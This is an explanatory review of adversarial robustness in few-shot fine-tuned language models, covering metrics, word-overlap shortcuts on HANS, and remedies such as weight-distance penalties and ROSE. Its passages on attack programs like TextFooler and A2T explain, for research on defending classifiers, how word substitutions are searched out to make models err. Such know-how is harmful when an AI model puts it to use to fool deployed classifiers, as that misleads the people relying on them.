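# Adversarial robustness of few-shot transfer learning in pre-trained language models

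## What few-shot transfer is and how a drop in accuracy is measured

Few-shot transfer means adapting a pre-trained language model to a new task with a small number of labelled examples, often a few dozen. A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to words in a text. Pre-training, the long first stage of its training, adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its output) on a large body of ordinary text, without labels for any particular task. The network gains most of what it needs to process language in that stage, so a developer who wants to sort film reviews into positive and negative can start from the pre-trained network and add perhaps 32 labelled reviews. Training from scratch would take many thousands of labelled reviews. Adversarial robustness is how well the resulting classifier keeps its accuracy on inputs that somebody has altered or written to make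 it fail.

Good accuracy on ordinary text is a poor guide to adversarial robustness. In *Adversarial Robustness of Prompt-based Few-Shot Learning for Natural Language Understanding*, Nookala, Verma and colleagues (2023) adapted ALBERT-xxlarge, a language model with 235 million weights, to SST-2 using 64 examples of each class. SST-2 is a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Accuracy averaged 94.0% on ordinary SST-2 sentences and 54.1% on a collection of misleading sentences for the same task. ALBERT dates from 2019, and many of the controlled experiments on this subject use models of about that age, so their figures do not describe the systems on sale in 2026. Researchers still use the older models, though. Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, trained BERT, from 2018, alongside newer models of up to seven billion weights.

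### Four ways to use a few labelled examples

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pre-trained BERT on 3.3 billion words from books and the English Wikipedia, hiding some of the words at random and training the network to restore them from the words on either side. GPT models learn to predict each next word from the words before it. Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled examples of one task. For each example, a loss function measures how far the model's output is from the correct label, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

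Here, K is the number of labelled examples per class. Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020), in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, set K at 16, which makes 32 examples for a two-class task. They used a second set of the same size to choose training settings, because a larger one would give a significant advantage and defeat the aim of learning from little data. Some authors instead write K for the total number of examples, and "few" can mean hundreds. Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned on 600 examples of their target task.

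There are four common ways to use such examples. The table shows how each one presents the same negative film review, "No reason to watch it.", to a model.

| Method | What the model receives | Where the label comes from | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier head | No reason to watch it. | A new output layer gives one score for "positive" and one for "negative" | All, including the new layer |
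| Prompt-based fine-tuning | No reason to watch it. It was ____. | The model fills the blank; "great" counts as positive, "terrible" as negative | All |
| PEFT | Either of the two inputs above | As above | A small added or selected set |
| In-context learning | I loved the movie! It was great. The plot made no sense. It was terrible. No reason to watch it. It was | The model continues the text with "great" or "terrible" | None |

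A classifier head is a new output layer on top of the pre-trained network. The network turns the review into a vector *h*, and the head multiplies *h* by a matrix *W* and converts the result into a probability for each class: *p* = softmax(*Wh*). The weights in *W* usually start at random values. Gao and colleagues count 2,048 new weights in a two-class head for RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT with 355 million weights, which makes learning from 32 examples hard. Devlin and colleagues had already found that fine-tuning the larger version of BERT was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so they restarted it several times and kept the best run.

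Prompt-based fine-tuning also updates the model's weights, but it poses the task as filling in or continuing text. The model's existing scores for words serve as the output layer, so no weights start from random values. In Gao and colleagues' test on SST-2 with K = 16, RoBERTa-large reached a clean accuracy of 92.7% with the template in the table and 81.4% with a classifier head. Replacing "great" and "terrible" with "cat" and "dog" lowered accuracy only to 91.5%, but using "terrible" for positive and "great" for negative lowered it to 83.2%. Fine-tuning can evidently attach a label to an arbitrary word, but it has more trouble with a word that means the opposite of the label.

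Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) trains only a small set of weights and leaves the rest fixed. LoRA (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes each chosen weight matrix, adds to it the product of two much thinner matrices, and trains only those two. For RoBERTa-large, this reduces the number of trained weights from 355 million to 0.8 million. Other PEFT methods insert small trainable modules between the layers (adapters) or train only the constant terms in each layer (BitFit). A developer can combine PEFT with either a head or a prompt, because it only determines which weights are trained.

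In-context learning leaves the model's weights unchanged. The prompt contains labelled examples, and the model continues the pattern. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) made the method prominent in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, where they typically gave GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, 10 to 100 examples in the prompt. They reserve the term "few-shot" for this setting, and call a prompt with one example "one-shot" and a prompt with only an instruction "zero-shot". The results depend heavily on the quality of the prompt and the abilities of the underlying model, according to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025).

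### Adversarial examples, challenge sets and data from other sources

In-distribution test data come from the same source as the training examples, and clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on unaltered in-distribution data. Three other kinds of test data can lower accuracy, each for a different reason.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) data occur naturally but come from a different source than the training data. For example, in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) took models trained on single sentences from SST-2 and tested them on whole paragraphs from the film site IMDb and on customer reviews from Amazon. These reviews differ from the SST-2 sentences in length, vocabulary and the habits of their writers, but nobody wrote them to mislead a classifier.

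A challenge set is a test set written to contradict one suspected shortcut, meaning a surface feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. HANS, for example, targets the shortcut of inferring that one sentence follows from another because they share words. Half of its items fit that rule and half break it, so a model that relies on the rule alone scores 50%. The items are the same for every model, and a model without the shortcut would handle many of them easily.

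An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed or written to make a model err, while a human would still give it the same correct label. Typical attempts would be swapping "reason" for "cause" in the review above or adding a misspelling. It is hard to ensure that the human label stays the same. Nookala and colleagues cite a finding from the work on Adversarial GLUE, a human-checked collection of adversarial examples for common language tasks, that in some cases as many as 90% of automatically constructed examples were invalid. In *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*, Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023) found that people labelling attacked texts were 11% less accurate and 15% less confident than on clean ones. Some of the errors that an attack causes are therefore reasonable answers to a text whose meaning has changed.

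Researchers use adversarial examples in two ways. The first is to test every model on the same fixed set, such as Adversarial GLUE. People can check the items once and compare scores across models, but the items are not tailored to the weaknesses of the model under test because the builders had no access to it. The second is to run an attack that searches for adversarial examples against the model itself. TextFooler, a widely used attack, deletes words in turn to find which ones most influence the prediction. It then tries synonyms for those words, checking that the whole sentence keeps a similar meaning. It needs only the model's outputs. A2T, which Turbal and colleagues ran alongside TextFooler, also uses the model's gradients, the rates at which the loss responds to small changes in the input.

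A search finds a separate set of sentences that fool each model, which is closer to what a determined adversary could do. The result depends heavily on the search program. In attacks by Raman and colleagues, the accuracy of RoBERTa-base with a classifier head on SST-2 fell from 93.6% on clean sentences to 40.2% under TextFooler and 70.3% under BertAttack, another word-substitution program. A score on a fixed set tends to overstate how well a model would resist someone free to probe it. A score under a search can understate this if nobody checks that the examples are valid, because invalid examples count as successful attacks, so scores from the two procedures do not belong in one ranking.

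### The measures and how they relate

Suppose a test has *N* inputs, the model classifies *C* of them correctly before an attack, and an attack on those *C* inputs makes it misclassify *F* of them. In the worked example, *N* is 1,000 sentences, *C* is 900 and *F* is 360.

| Measure | Formula | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | *C* / *N* | 900 / 1,000 = 90% |
| Adversarial accuracy (accuracy under attack, robust accuracy) | (*C* − *F*) / *N* | 540 / 1,000 = 54% |
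| Attack success rate (ASR) | *F* / *C* | 360 / 900 = 40% |
| Relative drop | (clean accuracy − adversarial accuracy) / clean accuracy | (90 − 54) / 90 = 40% |

The absolute drop is 36 percentage points. ASR equals the relative drop here because the attack starts from the same inputs used to measure clean accuracy. Substituting the first two formulas into the last gives (*C*/*N* − (*C* − *F*)/*N*) / (*C*/*N*), which reduces to *F*/*C*, the ASR. For example, on a gender bias detection task, Turbal and colleagues report that GPT-2 has a clean accuracy of 76.3%, an accuracy under attack of 46.0% and an ASR of 39.7%, which matches (76.3 − 46.0) / 76.3.

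The relative drop and the attack success rate (ASR) no longer agree when the adversarial examples are a separate collection. For example, the same model, with 90% accuracy on the 1,000 ordinary sentences, might be tested on 200 adversarial sentences made from harder originals, of which it would have classified only 150 correctly. If the alterations flip 42 of these, 108 remain right, which is again 54%. The relative drop from the ordinary test is still 40%, but the ASR is 42 out of 150, or 28%, and the rest of the drop comes from the harder originals. Computing the ASR requires the original of each adversarial sentence. The fall from 94.0% to 54.1% that Nookala and colleagues measured is a relative drop of 42.4%, but it compares two different collections, so it doesn't mean that the attack succeeded 42% of the time.

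A relative drop can also make a weak model look robust. With a classifier head and K = 64, the ALBERT model in the same experiments reached only 56.9% on RTE, a two-label task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and 53.3% on its adversarial version. The relative drop is 6.3%, which looks excellent. When trained on the full dataset, the same model fell from 88.4% to 73.0%, a much larger drop, but it was still almost 20 points more accurate on the adversarial sentences.

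The reason is the chance floor, the accuracy that a method can reach without using the input. On a task with *m* equally frequent classes it is 1/*m*, hence 50% for two classes. A model that starts at 56.9% has very little to lose before it reaches the level of a coin toss. To take the floor into account, one subtracts it from both accuracies:

share of above-chance accuracy kept = (adversarial accuracy − chance) / (clean accuracy − chance)

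When accuracy falls from 90% to 54% on a balanced two-class task, the model keeps (54 − 50) / (90 − 50), or a tenth, of the accuracy above chance that it had on clean text. Calling this a 40% relative drop understates the loss. With four equally frequent classes, chance is 25%, so the same fall leaves 29 of the original 65 points above chance, or about 45%.

Adversarial accuracy can nevertheless fall below the 50% expected from guessing. BERT-large, which Nookala and colleagues adapted to SST-2 with K = 64, scored 89.8% on ordinary sentences and 29.9% on adversarial ones. A score that low means that the altered sentences push the model towards the wrong label. An attack that searches for substitutions against the model can also bring accuracy below 50%, since it keeps trying them on each sentence until the answer flips or the options run out. In that kind of test, an accuracy of 54% means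 that the attack failed on 54% of the sentences, and comparing the score with chance is less informative about the model than it is for a fixed set of adversarial sentences.

A model with better clean accuracy usually also has better accuracy on shifted data, so it may look more robust merely because it is better overall. Liu and colleagues therefore compare two models of equal clean accuracy and call the one with the higher accuracy on shifted data more effectively robust. Two models rarely have exactly the same clean accuracy, so Liu and colleagues trained each kind on samples of many sizes and interpolated between the results. If *g*(*a*) is a method's accuracy on the shifted data when its clean accuracy is *a*, the advantage of method A over method B at that point is *g*_A(*a*) − *g*_B(*a*). For example, if method A would reach 70% on the shifted data at a clean accuracy of 85%, and method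 B 64%, A is ahead by 6 points. Raman and colleagues make the same kind of comparison with adversarial accuracy in place of accuracy on shifted data.

### What a "sudden" drop can mean

Descriptions of few-shot models often mention a sudden or sharp loss of accuracy. This can mean that accuracy differs between test sets, changes with the number of training examples, or varies between training runs.

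The drop from 94.0% to 54.1% is the difference between the same trained model's accuracy on a clean test set and on an adversarial one. It does not reflect a sudden change during training. The model was already just as vulnerable before the adversarial test, so the drop would surprise only a developer who had looked at clean accuracy alone.

Robustness could drop suddenly when K, the number of examples, falls below some threshold. Nookala and colleagues varied K for one prompt-based method, again with ALBERT-xxlarge on SST-2. At K = 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256, adversarial accuracy was 56.5%, 55.3%, 54.1%, 58.8% and 63.1%, while clean accuracy rose slowly from 92.6% to 94.7%. These results show no sudden drop, and a sixteenfold increase in labelled data raised adversarial accuracy by less than 7 points. Cohen and colleagues do show a steep decline. They trained PEFT models on ever smaller parts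 of Banking77, a collection of customer questions to a bank. Once the training set shrank below 1,000 examples, accuracy on test questions with swapped words fell by more than 50% in some cases. However, the swaps were random rather than selected by an attack, and the graph shows accuracy only on the noisy questions, so it cannot distinguish a loss of robustness from a failure to learn the task.

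Training runs differ in which examples happen to be labeled and in their random starting weights. Gao and colleagues therefore averaged over five random samples of training examples, and their models with a classifier head had a standard deviation of 3.8 points on clean SST-2. The spread can be wider on adversarial data. Nookala and colleagues found that a classifier head with K = 64 scored 37.7% on the adversarial version of MNLI, a three-class task, with a standard deviation of 9.3 points over five runs. The range within one standard deviation is 28% to 47%, and its lower end is below the 33% expected by chance. In the SST-2 series, the drop from 56.5% at K = 16 to 54.1% at K = 64 is smaller than the standard deviation at K = 16, which was 5.0 points. An apparent loss of robustness in a single run may therefore be ordinary variation between runs.

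### The objective of adversarial training

The remedy that researchers have tried most directly is adversarial training, which is training on perturbed inputs chosen to raise the model's loss. Cohen and colleagues write its objective in the standard form:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x+\delta\,\in\,S_x} L(x+\delta;\theta,y)\Big]$$

Here *θ* stands for the weights that training may change, (*x*, *y*) for an input and its label from the training data *D*, *L* for the loss, and *S*ₓ for the set of allowed versions of *x*. The inner maximum picks the allowed change *δ* that gives the highest loss. The expectation averages that loss over the data, and the outer minimum looks for weights that make the average small. Ordinary training is the case where *S*ₓ contains only *x* itself. If *S*ₓ is too narrow, the model trains on nothing new, and if it is too wide, it includes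 texts for which the label *y* is no longer correct.

For images, *δ* can be a small number added to each pixel. A number can't be added to a word, so text requires one of two substitutes. One is to perturb the embeddings, the vectors of numbers into which the model first converts words. Embeddings allow small additions, and the gradient gives a good approximation to the worst direction in a single step. The other is to change the text itself. *S*ₓ is then a list of rewrites, such as all versions of a sentence with one altered character or a handful of paraphrases, and the training procedure uses the one with the highest actual or estimated loss.

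Perturbing the embeddings takes little compute, but it does not cover every change a writer can make. When Cohen and colleagues plotted the vectors of altered sentences, most word-level edits lay close to the original, but many character-level edits lay well outside the region that small perturbations reach. A missing letter can break a word into unfamiliar pieces, which moves its vectors far from the original ones.

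Searching for the worst case also adds computation to every training step, and a developer generally has to repeat that computation for each new task. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) examines mathematically whether one round of adversarial training during pre-training could replace all the later ones, with the new task supplied only through examples in the prompt. For a strongly simplified network and artificial data, one round is enough in the limit of great depth, but clean accuracy is somewhat lower and the prompt needs more examples than it would for ordinary prediction.

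## How a few examples teach a model to rely on word overlap

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. MNLI, a widely used dataset for the task, labels each pair of sentences as entailment (the hypothesis follows), contradiction (the premise rules it out) or neutral (neither). When the two sentences share most of their words, the label is usually entailment. A model can therefore get many answers right by checking for shared words, but this gives the wrong answer for "the cat chased the mouse" and "the mouse chased the cat".

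The pattern is hard to remove even when dataset builders try. *SEA-NLI* (2026) describes a new collection of inference pairs about Southeast Asian culture, which its builders filtered to even out word overlap. Entailment pairs still had the highest overlap afterwards (0.41, against 0.34 for contradiction and 0.30 for neutral). A rule that used only overlap had an F1 score of 57% before filtering and 54% after. F1 combines precision (how often a predicted label is correct) with recall (how many of the cases that truly have a label are given it). Guessing among three equally frequent labels would score about 33%.

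### MNLI accuracy rises while HANS accuracy falls

Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, measured how far few-shot transfer makes a model depend on this shortcut. They applied prompt-based fine-tuning to RoBERTa-large, using a prompt that joined the two sentences with a blank, as in "The managers near the scientist resigned? ____, the scientist resigned." They counted "yes" in the blank as entailment, "maybe" as neutral and "no" as contradiction. They doubled the training set size K step by step from 16 to 512, and for each size took the median result from five random training samples. Because a pre-trained model can fill a blank without fine-tuning, they also had a zero-shot score for the same model and prompt.

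Their challenge set for MNLI was HANS, in which every hypothesis reuses words from its premise. Two of its pairs show how the shortcut succeeds and fails:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | Answer from word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actors that danced saw the author. | The actors saw the author. | Entailment | Right |
| The managers near the scientist resigned. | The scientist resigned. | Non-entailment | Wrong |

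HANS has three parts. In the lexical-overlap part, the hypothesis may use the premise's words in any order. In the subsequence part, it is an unbroken stretch of the premise, as in the example about the managers. In the constituent part, it is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as "the artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran". HANS has only two labels, so Utama and colleagues added the model's probabilities for neutral and contradiction to get one for non-entailment.

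They repeated the experiment on two other datasets. SNLI has the same three labels as MNLI, and its challenge set, the Scramble Test, includes pairs such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man" and the same sentence with the man and the woman swapped. In QQP, the task is to decide whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates. Its challenge set, PAWS, includes pairs such as "Who pays for Hillary's campaigning for Obama?" and the same question with the names swapped.

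Between zero-shot use and K = 512, accuracy rose from 51.1% to 84.3% on MNLI but fell from 62.6% to 54.8% on HANS. Accuracy rose from 49.7% to 88.1% on SNLI but fell from 64.7% to 50.1% on the Scramble Test. F1 rose from 35.4 to 82.1 on QQP but fell from 51.8 to 29.6 on PAWS.

The zero-shot model scores higher on HANS than on MNLI because HANS has two labels and MNLI has three, so random guessing is more accurate on HANS. On a scale where chance is 0% and a perfect score is 100%, the model reached 27% on MNLI and 25% on HANS without fine-tuning, so it was about equally competent at both. After fine-tuning with K = 512, it reached 76% on MNLI and 10% on HANS. Fine-tuning therefore removed more than half of the model's modest ability on HANS while greatly improving its MNLI score.

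The result also held with other prompts and models. With three other templates, HANS accuracy fell from 61.3–62.0% to 52.7–56.0%. RoBERTa-base's accuracy fell from 58.1% to 49.9%, and BERT-large's from 55.4% to 50.0%. At K = 512, a classifier head did no better than a prompt, scoring 81.4% on MNLI and 52.6% on HANS. All of these models date from 2018 and 2019.

### How a balanced test set hides the failure

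Overall accuracy on HANS is (*E* + *N*) / 2, where *E* is a model's accuracy on the entailment pairs and *N* its accuracy on the rest, for which word overlap points to the wrong answer. Answering "entailment" every time therefore scores 50%. On the lexical-overlap part, Utama and colleagues found that *E* reached 100% as K grew while the median of *N* fell below 10%, which puts the average of the two below 55%. The model was answering "entailment" for nearly every pair, but the average alone can't distinguish this from guessing.

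Accuracy on HANS fell gradually as K increased, while accuracy on MNLI rose quickly over the same range and then levelled off. More MNLI validation examples would not have revealed the problem, because they would contain the same pattern as the training sample.

Sixteen examples per class can be enough to teach a model the word-overlap shortcut. Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, trained the same model with the same template on 16 MNLI examples per class and measured 98.7% accuracy on HANS's entailment pairs and 7.4% on its non-entailment pairs. This is as lopsided as the result Utama and colleagues got on the lexical-overlap part with far more data. The length of training may explain part of the difference between the two studies. When Utama and colleagues trained on 32 examples per class for 10 to 50 passes through the data, accuracy on non-entailment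 pairs dropped in the early passes and then stayed low. The gradual decline they reported is thus a finding about one training recipe.

Kavumba and colleagues also shuffled the words within each HANS sentence. On entailment pairs, the model still gave the original label for 90% to 92%, depending on the part of HANS, compared with 97% to 100% for intact sentences. On non-entailment pairs, it gave the original label for 7% to 12%. These percentages are not accuracies in the usual sense, because a shuffled sentence has no clear meaning, but they show that the model answers "entailment" for nearly any pair with shared words, in any order. When the training sample came from SNLI, the shortcut was weaker and much less stable, with an accuracy of 57.0% on non-entailment lexical-overlap pairs and a standard deviation of 17.8 points over three runs.

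Two models from 2024 show the same asymmetry in a milder form. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with LoRA on 1,000 MNLI examples and tested them on all 30,000 pairs of HANS. They merged neutral and contradiction into one label during training, so the models' MNLI scores are not comparable with those of a three-label model.

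| Model and training sample | MNLI | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment | HANS, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, 16 per class (Kavumba and colleagues) | 66.7 (three labels) | 98.7 | 7.4 | about 53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 1,000 in total (Gao, Zhang and colleagues) | 92.0 (two labels) | 99.9 | 39.2 | 69.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, 1,000 in total (Gao, Zhang and colleagues) | 92.8 (two labels) | 99.2 | 45.1 | 72.2 |

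Both newer models score about 70% overall but are still wrong on more than half of the pairs that contradict the shortcut. They are about twenty times as large as RoBERTa-large, saw more examples and were trained with LoRA rather than by updating all weights, so the table cannot show which of these changes helped. Without a zero-shot score for the two models, it is unclear whether fine-tuning raised or lowered their HANS accuracy.

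More training data does not by itself remove the asymmetry. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT-base reached 84.6% accuracy on MNLI, compared with the 63.2% that Utama and colleagues got with K = 512. But its accuracy was 52.4% on HANS and 9.5% on lexical-overlap pairs without entailment, the latter with a standard deviation of about 10 points.

The evidence is weaker for models that are not fine-tuned. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, given only prompts, tends to be less accurate on metaphorical inference pairs when the two sentences share fewer words. Accuracy also tended to be lower on longer sentences, so the correlation with overlap could have another cause.

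### Where the shortcut comes from

Utama and colleagues propose that fine-tuning fits the pre-trained weights too closely to a small sample that contains "very few to no counter-examples" to the word-overlap shortcut.

Suppose that 2% of the non-entailment pairs in a dataset have complete word overlap. A sample with K = 16 holds 32 non-entailment pairs, so the probability that it contains no counterexample to the word-overlap shortcut is 0.98³², or about 52%. In such a sample, the shortcut and the correct rule agree on every overlapping pair, so the loss on those pairs favors neither.

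Gao, Zhang and colleagues built an artificial task with this property. Each example gives two numbers and an answer, such as 13 and 17 with the answer 15. Two rules fit every training example: "add 2 to the first number" and "subtract 2 from the second". They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 200 examples and then tested it on inputs for which the rules give different answers, such as 17 and 5, where the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3. The model followed the first rule on 65.3% of the test inputs and the second on 34.7%. Nothing in the training examples favoured either rule, so the preference must have come from the pre-trained model and the course of training.

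The scarcity of counterexamples does not fully explain the results on HANS, though. If 2% of non-entailment pairs are counterexamples, a sample with K = 512 would have about 20 among its 1,024 non-entailment pairs. If scarcity were the only cause, the shortcut should weaken as K grows, but in Utama and colleagues' experiment it became stronger. This is probably because the number of overlapping entailment pairs, which support the shortcut, grows in about the same proportion as the number of counterexamples. Utama and colleagues give a similar explanation in their appendix, but they did not count the two kinds of pairs in their samples.

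They checked whether the cause could be the number of weight updates, which also grows with the sample. One pass through 512 examples per class, in batches of eight, takes 192 updates, and a sample with 32 per class needs 16 passes to match that. The model trained on the smaller sample still had higher HANS accuracy after the same number of updates, so the amount of data seems to matter more than the number of updates.

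Removing the training pairs that support the shortcut is not enough to teach a model the correct rule. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (2025) reports an experiment that removed all entailment pairs with high word overlap from the MNLI training data, along with the contradiction pairs whose hypothesis contains a negation. Standard training on the remaining pairs gave 54.3% accuracy on HANS. The model may not have improved because the deletions left it few examples of how to judge sentences that share many words. The test is not decisive, because accuracy on MNLI itself was only 58.9%, and a model that has learned so little of the task would probably do badly on HANS too.

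The zero-shot scores support the second claim, that fine-tuning overwrites useful behaviour learned in pre-training. With the same prompt, the model scored 62.6% on HANS before fine-tuning and 54.8% after it. The drop on PAWS was much larger. But 62.6% on a two-way choice is not strong evidence that the pre-trained model understood the sentences. It may have been free of the shortcut largely because it had not yet learned to connect any feature of the input with the labels.

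*Shortcuts in the Tail* (Sun and Troitskii, 2026) gives a more clear-cut demonstration. Before fine-tuning, a small instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, classified film reviews with about 88% accuracy. Sun and Troitskii then fine-tuned it on reviews in which a fixed marker appeared at the start of every negative review and no positive one. On a test set where the marker was equally common in both classes, accuracy fell to about 51%, because the model now relied on the marker. The marker predicted the label perfectly in training, whereas word overlap in MNLI is an imperfect guide, so the experiment shows that fine-tuning can displace an existing skill but gives little evidence of how often this happens.

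### Keeping the weights close to their pre-trained values

If fine-tuning damages the model by moving its weights too far, a natural remedy is to charge for the distance. Utama and colleagues treated the problem as a case of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new data. They started from elastic weight consolidation, a method from 2017 that penalises changes to each weight according to how important that weight was for the original task. Estimating the importance requires samples of the original training data, and for a pre-trained language model that means the pre-training text. Utama and colleagues avoided this by treating all weights as equally important, which gives the loss

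$$L_{rFT} = \alpha\, L_{FT} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

Here *L*_FT is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, *θ*ᵢ is the current value of a weight, and *θ*ᵢ* is its pre-trained value. The constant *λ*, which they set to 5,000, determines the strength of the penalty. The gradient of the second term pulls each weight back towards its pre-trained value, in proportion to how far it has moved.

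The balance *α* changes during training according to a schedule:

$$\alpha(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(t-t_0)}}$$

They set *k* to 0.01 and *t*₀ to 60% of the total number of steps. In a run of 1,000 steps, *α* is about 0.002 at the start, 0.5 at step 600 and 0.98 at the end. The penalty therefore dominates early in training, when large updates could do the most damage, and the weight gradually shifts to the labelled examples.

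Utama and colleagues compared the penalty with a cruder way of limiting change, freezing the lower layers and fine-tuning only the upper ones. They froze the lowest 6, 12 or 18 of RoBERTa-large's 24 layers. The table shows the medians for K = 512, with zero-shot scores for reference.

| Method | MNLI | HANS | SNLI | Scramble | QQP (F1) | PAWS (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 51.1 | 62.6 | 49.7 | 64.7 | 35.4 | 51.8 |
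| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.3 | 54.8 | 88.1 | 50.1 | 82.1 | 29.6 |
| Distance penalty | 82.7 | 60.2 | 87.6 | 55.4 | 81.5 | 37.1 |
| 18 layers frozen | 76.5 | 61.6 | 84.5 | 45.3 | 78.6 | 35.6 |
| 12 layers frozen | 83.5 | 54.3 | 87.1 | 50.5 | 81.9 | 35.3 |
| 6 layers frozen | 84.2 | 52.9 | 87.9 | 50.1 | 82.1 | 32.7 |

The penalty raised all three challenge scores but lowered scores on the ordinary test sets by 0.5 to 1.6 points. On HANS, it recovered about two thirds of the score lost in fine-tuning, but on PAWS and the Scramble Test it recovered only about a third. It helped most at moderate sample sizes, around K = 32, and on the lexical-overlap part of HANS. A score of 60.2% is only about 10 points above chance, so the penalty reduces the harm from fine-tuning, but the model still doesn't handle overlapping sentences well.

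Freezing gave mixed results. With 18 frozen layers, the model did better on HANS than with the penalty, but it lost almost 8 points on MNLI, and its Scramble score fell below that of ordinary fine-tuning. Freezing 12 or 6 layers improved the PAWS score and slightly lowered the HANS score. The penalty restrains every layer a little, whereas freezing leaves the upper layers unrestrained, and perhaps those layers are enough to learn the shortcut.

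Sun and Troitskii tried a related correction after training. They subtracted the pre-trained weights from the fine-tuned ones, used singular value decomposition to split the difference into components, and kept only the largest 5% to 20% of them. They tested this on three models, including Gemma 3 1B from 2025, and four datasets, including MNLI and QQP. For each combination, they measured the gap in accuracy between examples where a shortcut works and examples where it fails. The gap shrank by 23% to 68% across all twelve combinations, while accuracy fell by less than 2 points. The gap shrank least for Gemma on MNLI.

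They suggest that fine-tuning stores the task in the large components and the shortcut in the small ones. They also concede that part of the improvement may come from moving the model back towards its pre-trained state, which is what Utama and colleagues' penalty does during training. The method needs no extra data or retraining, but it requires a model in which all the weights could change during fine-tuning. On a dataset of toxic comments, models trained with LoRA had larger gaps at the same accuracy.

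### Selecting which weights may change

The distance penalty treats every weight alike. *ROSE* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) instead uses two criteria to select which weights to update at each training step, and leaves the rest unchanged.

The first criterion is sensitivity to small disturbances. The method runs the same input through the model twice with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, so the two outputs differ slightly. It then computes how strongly each weight influences that difference and blocks updates to the most sensitive weights. The second criterion compares the size of the current gradient with a running average of earlier gradients. It blocks updates to the weights where the two are most out of proportion, on the idea that such abrupt updates are more likely to fit a peculiarity of the current examples. A combined version averages the two masks.

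Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on the full training sets of four tasks and tested it on the ordinary and adversarial versions of each. With the combined masks, average adversarial accuracy rose from 55.4% to 64.3%, while clean accuracy fell only from 92.2% to 91.9%. Most of the gain came from QQP, where adversarial accuracy rose from 40.6% to 60.5%. Child-Tuning, an earlier method that updates only the weights most informative for the task, averaged 53.7% on the adversarial versions, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning. Updating fewer weights is therefore not enough to improve robustness, and the choice of weights matters. Because the study used full training sets and a different kind of test, its results don't show how the masks would perform with 16 examples or on HANS.

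### Changing how the model learned the ability in the first place

Another approach begins before fine-tuning. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, asked whether the way a model acquires an ability affects how well the ability survives later training. They pre-trained models of 135 million and one billion weights on general web text, trained them further on a specialised collection, such as music, and then fine-tuned them on something unrelated, such as chemistry. In some runs they also mixed part of the specialised collection into the pre-training text.

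Early mixing made almost no difference to the music loss right after the second stage, as long as that stage ran until the loss stopped improving. But after fine-tuning on chemistry, the models that had trained on the music data early had forgotten less of it. The benefit remained when every model trained on the music data only once in total, although moving more of that single pass into pre-training made the music loss worse before the chemistry stage. A test right after training may therefore not show whether an ability will last.

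This fits Utama and colleagues' account of forgetting, but the evidence is indirect. Feng and colleagues measured only loss, because task accuracy at these model sizes is noisy and close to chance, and did not test shortcuts or adversarial inputs. Their last stage used 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than a few-shot sample. It remains an open question whether mixing sentence pairs like those in HANS into pre-training would protect a model from a few dozen misleading examples.

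### Supplying what the sample leaves out

Preserving the pre-trained weights can at best restore what the model knew before fine-tuning, which was not much on HANS. Further progress requires information that the labelled sample lacks. Gao, Zhang and colleagues supplied it as a written instruction. One version told the model to use the full meaning of both sentences and not to infer entailment from shared words. A misleading version told it to do the opposite. During training, they added a loss term that rewarded the correct label under the good instruction, and they subtracted a small multiple of the loss under the misleading one. The test prompts contained neither instruction.

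Accuracy on the non-entailment pairs of HANS rose from 39.2% to 47.5% for Llama and from 45.1% to 50.3% for Qwen, while MNLI accuracy changed by half a point or less. Putting the good instruction in front of each training example, without the additional loss terms, gave 42.3% for Llama and 43.4% for Qwen. The method needs no counterexamples, but someone has to know the shortcut and describe it in advance.

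*UNMASK* describes a method that searches for shortcuts automatically and then trains the model against them. For BERT-base, it raised accuracy on lexical-overlap pairs without entailment from 9.5% to 54.3% and overall HANS accuracy from 52.4% to 63.8%, while MNLI accuracy fell from 84.6% to 83.7%. The 54.3% figure had a standard deviation of almost 19 points across three runs, so a developer training a single model this way could not count on the improvement.

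## Four few-shot methods tested on Adversarial GLUE

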